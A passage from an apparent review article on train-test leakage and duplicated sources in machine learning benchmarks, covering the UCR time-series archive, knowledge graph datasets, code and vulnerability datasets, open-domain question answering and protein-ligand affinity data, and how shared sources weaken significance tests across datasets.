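PEMS-SF, Libras and EigenWorms remain in the core set of 66 datasets that Middlehurst and colleagues recommend for routine comparisons. Their paper came out in March 2026, months before the audit.

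PowerCons has almost as large a share of copies, but those copies add only about 0.3 points. Its series record electricity consumption, and the task is to tell the warm season from the cold. MiniRocket made only one mistake on the test set, so the copies could improve its result very little.

Crop and the two worm datasets fall in between. Crop's series each follow one pixel through satellite images of a single scene in one season, and neighbouring pixels may show the same field. Worms records the movement of roundworms, and WormsTwoClass contains the same data with the five strains merged into two classes. The source describes every case as a separate recording, which is hard to reconcile with the ten test series that also appear in the training set.

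Exact copies barely change the average score over the whole UCR archive. If we assume no excess accuracy on the 111 datasets without copies, and attribute all of the excess on the other 17 to copies, then copies raise MiniRocket's mean accuracy over the 128 datasets by about 0.09 percentage points. Only Crop, Worms and WormsTwoClass gain more than one point. A method that does worse on new series could gain more, but hardly enough to change a conclusion based on the average.

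#### Copies with conflicting labels

In ElectricDevices, MiniRocket did much worse on the copied series than on the others. Most of the copied series take only two values, because the appliance was either on or off during the day. Different appliances in different homes can easily produce the same series, and 54 groups of identical series have conflicting labels. A classifier that gives identical inputs the same label must get some of these wrong. The copies lowered MiniRocket's overall accuracy from 75.2% to 74.2%.

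This may not be a fault of the split. If two kinds of appliance sometimes produce identical records, a classifier would face the same ambiguity in practice, and deleting those cases would make the task look easier than it is. Strawberry is more likely to contain an error. One food spectrum appears in both the training and test sets with different labels, and MiniRocket misclassified the test copy, which lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points.

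#### Retraining without the copies

The higher accuracy on copied series reflects both the effect of the copies and any difference in difficulty, as it did for images. Swelam and colleagues therefore removed the duplicates from the training sets, retrained MiniRocket and tested it again. Accuracy fell on several datasets, so easier cases do not fully explain the high scores on copied series.

The archive also contains train-test copies in two datasets that each come in two versions, with the same test set but a regular or a small training set. In the freezer data, 27 of the 2,850 test series match series in the small training set, and only one matches a series in the regular set. In the insect data, 15 of the 249 test series match the small set and none match the regular one. The small sets therefore cannot be subsets of the regular ones. Perhaps the curators drew them partly from cases that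 are also in the test set. The copies change MiniRocket's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in both datasets, because it already classifies about 97% of the other freezer series and 99% of the other insect series correctly.

### Recordings and people that appear in both sets

In the remaining 24 datasets, the training and test series share a source. A script that only compares files would pass these datasets because they contain no exact copies across the split.

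In the simplest case, ECG200, the heartbeats come from a single recording. ECG5000 also comes from one long recording of one patient. Of the seven UCR datasets with heart signals, the auditors marked five as a concern and two as unclear. A score on any of the seven is not good evidence that a method would work on a new patient.

SemgHandMovementCh2 contains muscle signals recorded by skin electrodes while five people made six kinds of grasp. The training and test sets both include grasps from all five people, taken from the same recording sessions. Test accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a classifier would recognise the grasps of a sixth person, or even those of the same five people after the electrodes were removed and reattached. In a companion dataset, SemgHandGenderCh2, the task is to predict the sex of the same five people, which a classifier can do by learning to recognise each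 individual.

In some datasets, each class comes from a single recording. For SonyAIBORobotSurface1, a robot made one continuous recording on each surface, and the task is to identify the surface. Anything else that differed between the recordings also predicts the label. A new split would not help, because every test case would still come from a recording that also supplied training cases. ECGFiveDays has the same problem, since its two classes are heartbeats recorded on two different dates.

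Other datasets have closely related cases in their training and test sets. In Yoga, the task is to tell two actors apart by their outlines in video frames. The training and test sets share no exact copies, but each training frame closely resembles some test frame. The median distance between such pairs is 2.09, compared with 23.8 for random pairs. In Wafer, six sensors monitored each wafer during manufacture, and the archive treats the six traces as separate cases. Swelam and colleagues matched the cases to the raw files and found 690 wafers and 99 of the 104 production runs on both sides of the split. Every training case has another trace of the same wafer in the test set.

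Leakage from such sharing may have helped algorithms on some of the easiest UCR datasets, but it does not look like the general reason these datasets are easy. In 2018, Dau and colleagues listed twelve datasets on which at least one algorithm had reached 100% accuracy. Only three of them (ECGFiveDays, GunPoint and Wafer) are rated "concern", a slightly smaller share than in the archive as a whole. Five are unclear, three are artificial, and one, Trace, is among the seven that passed.

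### When the same person should appear in both sets

Having the same person in both the training and test sets is a fault only if the model is meant for new people. Swelam and colleagues apply two rules. If the task is to recognise a class, such as a type of grasp, in new people, all of a person's cases must go in the same set. If the task is to identify known individuals, those individuals must appear in both sets, but their test cases must come from recordings not used in training.

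The three pig datasets break the second rule. The task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced a pressure signal, so every pig has to be in the training set. For each pig, the training set contains the first 2,000 measurements from a recording made before an induced injury and the first 2,000 from one made after it. The test set contains the next two stretches of each recording. A classifier may therefore recognise the conditions of that day's measurement as well as the pig.

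The first rule depends on a guess about how people will use the model, as the two smartwatch datasets show. The auditors marked GesturePebbleZ2, which tests a model on new wearers, as separated, and GesturePebbleZ1, which tests it on familiar wearers in a later session, as a concern. But a later session is a sensible test for a watch that learns its owner's movements. For another group of gesture datasets, UWaveGestureLibrary, the auditors accepted shared users because the original system was built for familiar users, and checked only whether the recording days were separate. GesturePebbleZ1 would pass by that standard, so whether it belongs in the list of 41 depends on what the dataset is meant to test.

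The lower baseline scores on GesturePebbleZ2 do not isolate the effect of familiar wearers, because its training set also covers only two people instead of four. A classifier trained on a narrower range of movement styles would probably do worse even on familiar wearers.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues gave the early general statement of the problem in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017). Using human activity sensor data and a simulation, they found that splitting by record often greatly overstated accuracy compared with splitting by person. The size of this gap depends on how much people differ and how many of them are in the training set, so the result cannot be used to correct accuracy figures for the UCR archive. The audit did not measure such a gap, and its accuracy figures cover only exact copies.

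### Does it matter for comparing algorithms?

The archive's curators could fairly reply that they never presented it as a model of real-world use. Dau and colleagues accepted the complaint about poor documentation ("mea culpa") and explained that the archive began as a small personal project for one laboratory. They also acknowledged that it favoured data that were easy to obtain and reflected the curators' own interests, which include insects and arrowheads. The briefing for the 2018 release includes a caveat about real-world problems, but also a statement that researchers generally found the archive very useful.

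Swelam and colleagues agree that it remains a reasonable instrument for comparing algorithms. This is right if the method that does best on familiar recordings also does best on new ones. That may be true, but the audit cannot settle it because the auditors scored only MiniRocket. For example, a classifier that is very sensitive to the exact shape of a signal could win when the same person supplies both the training and test sets, but lose to a cruder one when the wearer changes.

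The defence is weaker for exact copies with matching labels, because a classifier can label them correctly by memorising the training data, whatever the purpose of the comparison. But these copies barely change the archive's average. The shared recordings affect more datasets, and their effect on rankings is unknown.

### How pooling and resampling can undo a careful split

Many researchers merge the training and test sets, draw new splits at random and average the results instead of relying on the archive's fixed splits. This makes results on small test sets steadier. Dau and colleagues set out rules for it: the first split should be the original one, all methods should get the same splits, and each new split should keep the original sizes and class proportions.

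None of these rules keeps all the recordings of one person or object on the same side of the train-test split. Dau and colleagues knew this, and wrote that it is "wrong to merge and resample" EthanolLevel, the counterfeit whisky dataset. The dataset has only twenty bottle types and many spectra of each, so a random split will almost certainly put every type in both the training and test sets, an overlap its makers had taken care to avoid.

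Random resampling of EthanolLevel continued despite the warning about it. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2024) reports a large comparison of classifiers on 112 UCR datasets, with 30 splits per dataset. One is the original split, and the other 29 are random splits that preserve only the class proportions. The usual selection of 112 datasets includes EthanolLevel. *The Canonical Interval Forest (CIF) Classifier for Time Series Classification* (2020) gives the selection criteria. The series must have equal length and no missing values, and Fungi is also excluded because of its training set. Bagnall is an author of both the warning and the 2024 comparison.

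The 2024 comparison also added 30 datasets, including equal-length versions of the two smartwatch datasets, GesturePebbleZ1 and GesturePebbleZ2. Z1 has 132 training and 172 test gestures, and Z2 has 146 and 158, but both contain the same 304 gestures by the same four people. Once the training and test sets are pooled and reshuffled, the two datasets differ only in the size of the training set. Z2 no longer tests classifiers on new wearers in 29 of its 30 splits, and Z1 no longer tests them on a later session.

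The auditors marked seven datasets as separated. Five were deliberately split that way: EthanolLevel, GesturePebbleZ2 and the three GestureMidAir datasets, which put different people in the training and test sets. Resampling by class alone removes the separation in all five. The other two stay separated because each series comes from a different star or a different simulated event.

Resampling can erase other deliberate differences between training and test sets. The test set of FordB, a vehicle dataset, comes from noisier operating conditions than the training set, and the original researchers reportedly collected the Strawberry test set independently. After pooling, the training and test cases in each dataset come from the same mixture. Lee's *UCR Archive 2018 (resplit ver.)* (2024) re-splits the whole archive 80/20, partly because the training and test sets of some datasets showed clearly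 different patterns. A uniform mixture makes sense for training models that generate series, as Lee intended, but the original splits may have been meant to test classifiers on data that differ from the training set.

Random splits also make the problem worse for datasets where leakage was only a possibility. The Meat dataset, for example, has two spectra from each of 60 samples, and nobody knows whether the original split kept the pairs together. If a random split puts half of the 120 spectra in the training set, each test spectrum has about an even chance (60 in 119) of having its partner there, and at least one pair will almost certainly be separated. Averaging over 30 such splits gives a more stable result but doesn't remove the bias they share.

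How much this inflates scores on EthanolLevel is an open question, but answering it would not take new experiments. The code for the 2024 comparison, tsml-eval's *Bake off redux*, numbers the original split 0, and the results are public. Comparing each method's score on split 0 with its average over the other 29 splits would give a first estimate, although a score on a single split depends partly on chance.

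Class-only resampling is still routine. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) follows the 30-split procedure. *Global-Local and Window-Concatenated Functional Random Forests* (2026) pools the official training and test sets of 19 UCR datasets and draws four new splits of each, "as is customary", but keeps the official split of a twentieth because of computing time. Nine of the twenty are on the audit's list of concerns, including PowerCons, WormsTwoClass and ECG200. Pooling leaves the copies in these datasets and changes only which pairs are divided between training and test sets, so it can separate two copies that were originally in the same set.

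Research on series with several channels is less exposed, because most of it uses the fixed splits. Of 155 papers that tested new methods on the UEA archive, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues found 26 that reported some form of resampling. They used only the default splits in their own benchmark of the enlarged archive and hope to add standard cross-validation folds that account for how each dataset was created.

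Folds that keep related samples together can leave some classes out of the test set. The enlarged archive includes S2Agri, a collection of satellite pixel series from France whose makers put all the pixels from each parcel of land on the same side of the split. This avoids the problem suspected in Crop, where pixels from one field may be in both sets. But in a version of S2Agri with 34 classes, some classes occur on too few parcels to appear in both sets, and these are missing from the test set.

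## Test cases closely related to training cases in graphs, code, text and molecules

A test case can leak even if the training set contains no copy of it. Its answer may follow from a training case by a simple rule, or a training case may be so similar that the same answer fits both. Researchers have to work out how the test and training cases are related before they can count these leaks.

### Reversed facts in knowledge graphs

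A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (*A Room with a View*, directed by, James Ivory). These graphs are always incomplete, and researchers train models to fill the gaps. In the usual test, called link prediction, the model receives a triple with one entity missing and ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate. Hits@1 is the share of cases where the right entity ranks first. The mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the right entity's rank, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1.

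For years, most papers used two datasets. FB15k has 592,213 triples from Freebase, a general collection of facts, and WN18 has 151,442 from WordNet, a database of English words. Freebase stored each fact in both directions, so if the test set contains the triple above, the training set probably contains (James Ivory, director of, *A Room with a View*). A program can learn that the two relations are inverses by counting how often their entity pairs match. It can then find the film's director, without any other information about films or directors, by looking for a "director of" triple that ends in the film and returning the entity at the start.

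Toutanova and Chen pointed out in 2015 that test triples in knowledge graph benchmarks can have their reverse in the training set. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that this was true of 41,529 of FB15k's 59,071 test triples (70.3%) and 4,658 of WN18's 5,000 (93.2%). To measure the effect on scores, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, built a model that only reverses triples. Its Hits@1 was 65.8% on FB15k and 95.3% on WN18. The best results among the six learned models in their comparison were 69.2% and 93.9%.

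Toutanova and Chen had already replaced FB15k with FB15k-237, which keeps only one relation from each redundant pair. Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR from WN18 in a similar way. On FB15k-237, the reversing model's Hits@1 was 0.7%. Akrami and colleagues then trained a range of models on the old and new datasets. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks for some of these models. AMIE searches the graph for logical rules, and the other five represent entities and relations as lists of numbers.

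| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.521 | 0.224 |
| ComplEx | 0.516 | 0.249 | 0.902 | 0.398 |
| ConvE | 0.698 | 0.305 | 0.945 | 0.429 |
| RotatE | 0.791 | 0.337 | 0.950 | 0.476 |
| TuckER | 0.790 | 0.355 | 0.950 | 0.451 |
| AMIE | 0.797 | 0.308 | 0.940 | 0.357 |

Every model scores much lower on the repaired datasets, and some models' rankings change. ComplEx scores well above the older TransE on FB15k but below it on FB15k-237.

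Inflation accounts for only part of the drop, because the new test set is also harder for other reasons. Toutanova and Chen also removed every test triple whose two entities were linked in the training set by any relation. This excluded, for example, a person's place of death if the training set listed the same place as their birthplace, although neither fact implies the other. On the FB15k test triples with no redundant counterpart, ConvE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.454, compared with 0.305 on FB15k-237.

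Some of WN18RR's test set is still too easy. The dataset contains symmetric relations, such as the one linking "question" and "inquire" as related forms, and about a third of its test triples have their reverse in the training set, so the reversing model still has a Hits@1 of 35%. However, *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) reports that 212 entities in the test set never occur in training, so no model could reasonably predict about 6.7% of the test facts.

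Dettmers and colleagues also recommended a third dataset, YAGO3-10, on which their reversing model scored about 1%. But Akrami and colleagues found that two of its relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", mostly link the same people to the same teams. Of the 5,000 test triples, 2,561 have a duplicate in training under the other relation. A rule that uses such overlaps had a Hits@1 of 51.6%, higher than that of any embedding model tested.

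Both groups advised researchers to stop using FB15k and WN18. The repaired versions are now common, but the originals are still used. *Knowledge Graph Completion Method Combined With Adaptive Enhanced Semantic Information* (2023) evaluates its method on both originals and mentions in the same passage that a simple inversion rule does very well on them.

### Cloned files and patched functions

Programmers often copy files from one project to another, so collections of code from public repositories contain many near-duplicates. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, searched ten such collections by comparing the names and literal values in each file. Two files counted as near-duplicates if they shared at least 80% of their combined distinct names and values, and at least 70% when repeats were counted. The makers of all ten collections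 had taken steps to remove exact copies, but 4.7% to 68.7% of the files were still duplicates, depending on the collection.

In one large Java collection, a random split by file would leave 24.1% of the test files with a near-duplicate in training. Putting all of a project's files in either training or test would reduce that to 8.9%.

Allamanis trained a small language model on JavaScript to predict the next token (a word or symbol). Its accuracy was 55.1% on a test set that included duplicates of training files and 49.1% with those duplicates removed. For identifiers, the names that programmers make up, accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. When retrained without any duplicates, the model scored 49.2% and 8.3%, so the duplicates had barely helped it on new files. Larger versions of the model gained more from the duplicates, and Allamanis warned that comparisons on such data can be unfair to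 small models.

However, the strongest model does not always gain the most from duplicates. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, studied SecretBench, a benchmark for finding passwords and keys left in source code. In the part they used, 59.0% of the samples had the same surrounding code as another sample, and a further 9.4% had nearly the same code. They scored four models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. GraphCodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on code, scored 0.97 on the original data, 0.92 without exact duplicates and 0.90 on unique samples only. A random forest scored 0.89, 0.77 and 0.65. As in the malware benchmarks, duplicates had hidden much of the best model's lead. The training data also differed between the three tests, so duplicates may not explain the whole drop.

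#### Datasets of security flaws

A model's score can depend on whether duplicates are removed from the training set or the test set. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, examined a dataset for repairing security flaws, built by merging two older datasets that shared many samples. Of its 1,615 distinct test samples, 796 were also in the training set. The merger had obscured these exact copies, and researchers used the data in several papers without noticing them. Yadav and Wilson retrained four models after removing the shared samples from either the training set or the test set. The table gives the share of test samples for which each model produced exactly the recorded repair.

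| Model | Original data | Shared samples removed from training | Shared samples removed from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 41.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| VulRepair | 40.4% | 8.9% | 13.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.5% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| CodeBERT | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.8% |

Yadav and Wilson attribute the lower scores in the middle column to the smaller training set, which fell from 5,183 samples to 4,387. But the two columns also use different test samples, so the shared samples may have been harder to repair. UniXcoder led on the original data and came last after the first kind of removal. The order of the lower three models means little, though, because scores could vary by more than half from one training run to another.

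Datasets for detecting vulnerable code usually pair a function from before a fix, labelled vulnerable, with the version after it, labelled safe. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) built such a dataset in *Beyond the Diff*, with 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions. When they split it randomly by function, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set, and 50% had their own fixed version there. Splitting by commit (a recorded set of changes to a project) kept the two versions together and reduced the share with near-duplicates to 16%. A split by commit can still separate related changes. *BioDefect* (2026) describes two commits for the same flaw in Devign, an older dataset, that ended up on opposite sides of the split.

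A fixed version in the training set may not raise a detector's score when the vulnerable version is in the test set. The two differ by a median of two statements but have opposite labels, so the one-nearest-neighbour rule would often match the vulnerable version to the fixed one and mislabel it. Contradictory labels are common in this field. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) describes a clean-up of seven datasets that reduced 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code to 100,745. Only 22,767 of the removed pairs were plain repeats. In most of the others, the same code apparently appeared as both vulnerable and fixed once whitespace was ignored.

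Stricter benchmarks often correct labels and leakage together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, *Security Is Relative* (2026) cites the PrimeVul benchmark, on which some models' F1 scores fell from above 0.60 to below 0.05, a drop that cannot be attributed to leakage alone. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct.

### Questions asked twice

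In open-domain question answering, a model receives a factual question without any text that contains the answer. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three popular datasets, each split at random. None contained an exact duplicate question, but a test question could be a paraphrase of a training question. For example, "where are the cones in the eye located" might be in the test set and "where are cone cells located in the eye" in the training set.

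Lewis and colleagues had annotators compare 1,000 test questions from each dataset with training questions that had similar answers. Depending on the dataset, 27.5% to 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. A larger share of test questions, 58% to 72%, had an answer that also appeared in the training set.

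They then divided the test questions into three groups and scored several models on each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. FiD, RAG and DPR look up passages in Wikipedia before answering. T5 and BART rely on what they learned in training. The last model returns the answer to the most similar training question.

| Model | All questions | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New question, new answer |
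|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5 | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Nearest question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

BART's overall score is no better than that of the nearest-question method. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of this test set and contribute about 22 of BART's 26.5 points. They contribute about 23 of FiD's 51.4 points, so FiD's score depends on them much less. T5 is the best model on repeated questions but fourth overall.

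As with the images, these gaps also reflect differences in difficulty. Common answers such as countries and famous people nearly always occur in the training set, so the answers in the last column are rarer. Lewis and colleagues published their annotations, so others can report the three scores separately.

### Similar molecules in similar proteins

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. Chemists call the attached molecule a ligand, the pair a complex, and the strength of the attachment the binding affinity. Researchers train affinity-prediction models on PDBbind, a database of 19,443 complexes with measured affinities, and usually test them on CASF2016, a set of 285 complexes. Affinity is on a logarithmic scale, so a prediction that is off by one unit is off by a factor of ten.

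The test complexes come from PDBbind itself. *ATOM3D* (2020) points out that, by construction, every test protein is at least 90% identical to several training proteins. The common precaution, which *Surface-based multimodal protein–ligand binding affinity prediction* takes "to avoid data leakage", is to remove only the test complexes from the training data, so other complexes of the same proteins remain.

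Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, looked for training complexes that were close to a test complex in protein shape, ligand chemistry, ligand position and affinity (within one unit). They found such matches for 49% of the complexes in CASF2016 and an earlier version of that test set. To create a cleaner training set, CleanSplit, they removed 711 complexes that either matched a test complex in this way or had nearly the same ligand and a similar affinity. They also removed 1,451 that were redundant within the training set.

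The table gives root mean squared errors on CASF2016, so lower is better. Pafnucy is a neural network from 2018, and GEMS is Graber and colleagues' own network.

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five complexes with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
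| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without any protein data | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30. The error of a third network, GenScore, grew much less, to 1.362. Pafnucy had the lowest error of any model tested on the full CASF2016 set when trained on the original data, but it was the worst of the three networks when trained on CleanSplit. GEMS was the best of the three, but Graber and colleagues had reworked it after an early version did badly on the cleaned data, and they did not rework the other two.

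The last row helps explain how the leakage works. GEMS did fairly well on the original data without any information about the protein, so it cannot have been predicting how the two molecules fit together.

Graber and colleagues also scored GEMS on the 144 test complexes that never had a close match in PDBbind. When trained on the original data, GEMS had an error of 1.483 on these and 1.223 overall, so its error on the other 141 must have been roughly 0.88. After training on CleanSplit, its error was 1.367 on the 144 and about 1.24 on the 141. The close matches had therefore made the 141 look much easier than they were, although they were still somewhat easier than the 144 after the matches were removed. The improvement on the 144 is more surprising, because the training set had shrunk. Graber and colleagues suggest that redundant training data had encouraged memorisation.

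In an earlier repair, *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) divided the database so that similar proteins and ligands stay together, retrained four methods, and built a separate test set from structures published since 2020. *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes* (2024) proposes another split. Newer work has begun to use the repaired versions. *GRIPHIN* reports results on the old test set, CleanSplit and the leak-proof split, and *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models* uses a leak-proof split. Because several repaired versions are in use, readers have to check which one each score comes from before comparing scores.

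### How strict a split should be

One objection to these repairs is that people often use models on cases that resemble known ones. A chemist may be working on a protein with dozens of ligands already measured, and people type the same questions into search engines every day. A test that excludes everything familiar would understate how useful a model is to these users.

The objection holds only if the related case would be available when someone uses the model. Akrami and colleagues argue that this never happens with Freebase's reversed facts, because both directions entered the database together. A scanner for undiscovered security flaws cannot have trained on their fixes, because nobody has written them yet. Removing these relations makes the test more realistic.

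A vulnerability scanner should, however, catch a copy of an old flaw in another project, just as a malware detector should catch variants of old malware. Ouchebara and Dupont's main split puts older code in the training set and newer code in the test set, which matches real use. But it also drops any newer function that has a near-duplicate in the older code, so it cannot be used to measure how well a detector finds copied flaws.

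Allamanis makes a similar distinction between two coding tools. Programmers copy files they want to reuse instead of retyping them, so a tool that suggests the next token seldom has to predict duplicated code. JSNice, which restores readable names in scrambled JavaScript, often receives code bundled with well-known libraries. Its developers told Allamanis that it therefore needs to be trained and tested on many versions of the same library, and Allamanis agreed. JSNice's accuracy was 34.4% on new files only, instead of 55.0%, but users may see a different accuracy depending on how much of their code also appears in the training data.

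A split by similarity measures performance on cases that are at least a certain distance from the training data by one measure. A different measure or threshold can give a different score. The split also cannot rule out relations between test and training cases that its measure does not cover, as in YAGO3-10.

Filtering out training cases that resemble test cases can make a test too hard for some models. In building CleanSplit, Graber and colleagues kept training complexes that closely resemble a test complex but have a very different affinity, because such contrasts are informative. Any close matches left in the training set therefore have affinities more than one unit away from that of the test complex. A model that relies on resemblance may do worse on this test than in ordinary use, where some close matches would help it.

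Reporting a separate score for each degree of similarity avoids having to choose one threshold. If $A_k$ is a model's accuracy on group $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of that group among the cases a user will have, the expected accuracy is

$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

This assumes that the user's cases are about as hard as the test cases in the same group. In the question-answering results, FiD answered about 41% of the new questions correctly and T5 about 15%, with the two groups of new questions weighted by size. T5 was 6 points better on repeated questions, so it would be the better choice only if more than about 80% of a service's questions were repeats.

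## Several datasets cut from one source and counted as separate evidence

Even if every test set in an archive were independent of its training set, results on the archive could still overstate the evidence for a method. For example, if a paper reports 12 wins on 15 datasets and several of those datasets come from the same recordings, the result rests on fewer than 15 separate trials.

### How one source becomes several datasets

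Series in the UCR archive have only one channel, so adding a multi-channel recording means picking one channel or making a separate dataset from each. CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ each contain one axis of motion from the same recordings of cricket umpires' hand signals. AllGestureWiimoteX, Y and Z split up recordings of ten people making ten gestures with a game controller in the same way. Swelam and colleagues accept that a single channel is a useful test for a method that handles one sequence at a time, and object only to counting the channels as independent datasets.

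Curators can also make several datasets from the same data by changing the labels. The original GunPoint dataset, from 2003, records two actors either drawing a replica gun or pointing a finger. In 2018, Dau and colleagues had the same two actors repeat the actions and merged the old and new recordings into three more datasets. One is labeled by whether the actor drew or pointed, another by which actor it was, and the third by whether the recording dates from 2003 or 2018. The same 2003 recording can therefore appear in all four datasets. The three DodgerLoop datasets come from one traffic detector near a baseball stadium and are labeled by day of the week, by whether it was a weekend, and by whether there was a home game. The day of the week determines the weekend label.

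The largest group consists of ten datasets of finger-bone outlines from X-rays. Nine each pair one of three bones with one of three labels: the patient's age group, a score of bone development, or whether the outline was traced correctly. The tenth, PhalangesOutlinesCorrect, also uses the tracing label. One X-ray of a hand can supply several bones, so the same hands may recur across the group.

The Freezer and InsectEPG data, described earlier, each come in a regular and a small-training-set version with the same test set, as do the MixedShapes data. Dau and colleagues made these pairs because researchers had asked for ways to test methods that learn from few examples. The pairs serve that purpose, but a method that happens to do well on the shared test cases gets credit twice.

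### How many sources the UCR archive has

The audit's records and the curators' descriptions are enough to group much of the archive by source. The table lists the well-supported groups and the number of datasets in each.

| How the datasets in a group differ | Groups |
|---|---|
| Channel | UWaveGestureLibrary (4), Cricket (3), AllGestureWiimote (3), GestureMidAir (3), Pig (3), EOG eye movements (2) |
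| Label or choice of classes | SemgHand (3), DodgerLoop (3), Worms (2), FiftyWords and WordSynonyms (2) |
| Label and added recordings | GunPoint (4) |
| Bone and label | Finger bones (10) |
| Training set, split or alignment | Freezer (2), InsectEPG (2), MixedShapes (2), GesturePebble (2), FaceAll and FacesUCR (2) |
| Not clear from the records | SonyAIBORobotSurface (2), ToeSegmentation (2) |

These 19 source families contain 56 datasets. With the other 72 counted singly, the archive's 128 datasets come from 91 sources.

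The evidence is stronger for some groups than for others. Dau and colleagues describe how they made the GunPoint, Pig, GesturePebble and Freezer groups, so those are certain. For most of the others, the evidence is the audit, which gives one source description for each group. For the finger bones, *TSAQA* (2026), a benchmark that borrows 37 UCR datasets, also credits seven of the ten datasets to the same 2014 work. But a shared citation is weak evidence by itself, because *TSAQA* also gives a single reference for Wafer and ECG200, whose recordings are unrelated.

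The true number of sources may be lower, because there are eight looser links:

- Computers, ScreenType, RefrigerationDevices and the two kitchen-appliance datasets share one description in the audit.
- The two fetal heart datasets probably come from the same recordings, but the auditors could not confirm it.
- HouseTwenty comes from the same British household project as the Freezer data, though apparently from a different home.
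- Chinatown and MelbournePedestrian both contain pedestrian counts from Melbourne.
- BeetleFly and BirdChicken use different classes from one image collection.
- BME and UMD come from one artificial generator.
- PickupGestureWiimoteZ and ShakeGestureWiimoteZ have the same description.
- HandOutlines, like the finger bones, comes from X-rays of hands.

Merging all of these would leave 80 sources, but whether to merge them is partly a matter of judgment. BeetleFly and BirdChicken, for instance, share no pictures, so the reason to group them would be that their images were prepared in the same way and might suit the same methods.

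### How papers test a difference across datasets

The usual comparison starts with ranks. On each dataset, the most accurate method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied methods share the average of their ranks. Averaging a method's ranks over all the datasets gives its average rank. The Friedman test then checks whether the methods differ at all. For $m$ methods on $n$ datasets, with $R_i$ the sum of method $i$'s ranks, its statistic is

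$$S = \frac{12}{nm(m+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(R_i - \frac{n(m+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

If the methods were equally good, each rank sum would be close to $n(m+1)/2$ and $S$ would be small. A value of $S$ that is large for a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom is evidence that the methods are not all equally good.

To show which methods differ, papers draw a critical difference diagram. It places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those whose difference is not significant with a bar. In the original version, from 2006, two methods differed significantly if their average ranks were further apart than

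$$z^{*}\sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6n}}$$

where $z^{*}$ depends on the significance level and the number of comparisons. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that this rule can give absurd results, because the verdict on two methods depends on which other methods are in the study. In one of their examples, methods A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so there is nothing to choose between them. After three more methods join the comparison, the difference between A and B becomes significant.

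They recommended testing each pair of methods separately, with the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The sign test counts only wins and losses. The Wilcoxon test also uses the margins. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring which method won, then adds up the ranks of each method's wins and compares the two totals. Dau and colleagues advise users of the UCR archive to run the Friedman test and then pairwise Wilcoxon tests, with a correction for the number of pairs.

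This change made the comparison of two methods less dependent on the other methods, but it still assumes that the datasets are independent. Benavoli and colleagues state that assumption when they describe the Friedman test, and the pairwise tests need it too. The assumption matters because all these tests become more sensitive as the number of datasets, $n$, grows. With five methods and the value of $z^{*}$ that Benavoli and colleagues use, the critical difference in average rank is 0.55 for 128 datasets and 0.66 for 91. Counting datasets instead of sources can therefore make a smaller difference significant.

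Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023). They doubt that benchmark results are a random sample from any meaningful population, and suggest treating the p-value only as a description of how strongly the results favour one method. They would report it with the mean difference in accuracy and the counts of wins, ties and losses. This is sensible, but it does not solve the problem of shared sources, because the finger-bone datasets can still account for up to ten of the wins.

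### What shared sources do to a p-value

Suppose a new method beats an old one on 12 of 15 datasets. If the two were equally good and the datasets independent, each dataset would be a fair coin toss. The chance of at least 12 heads in 15 tosses is

$$\frac{455 + 105 + 15 + 1}{2^{15}} = 0.0176$$

Doubling this, because the old method could have been the one that won 12, gives $p = 0.035$. Most papers would call that significant.

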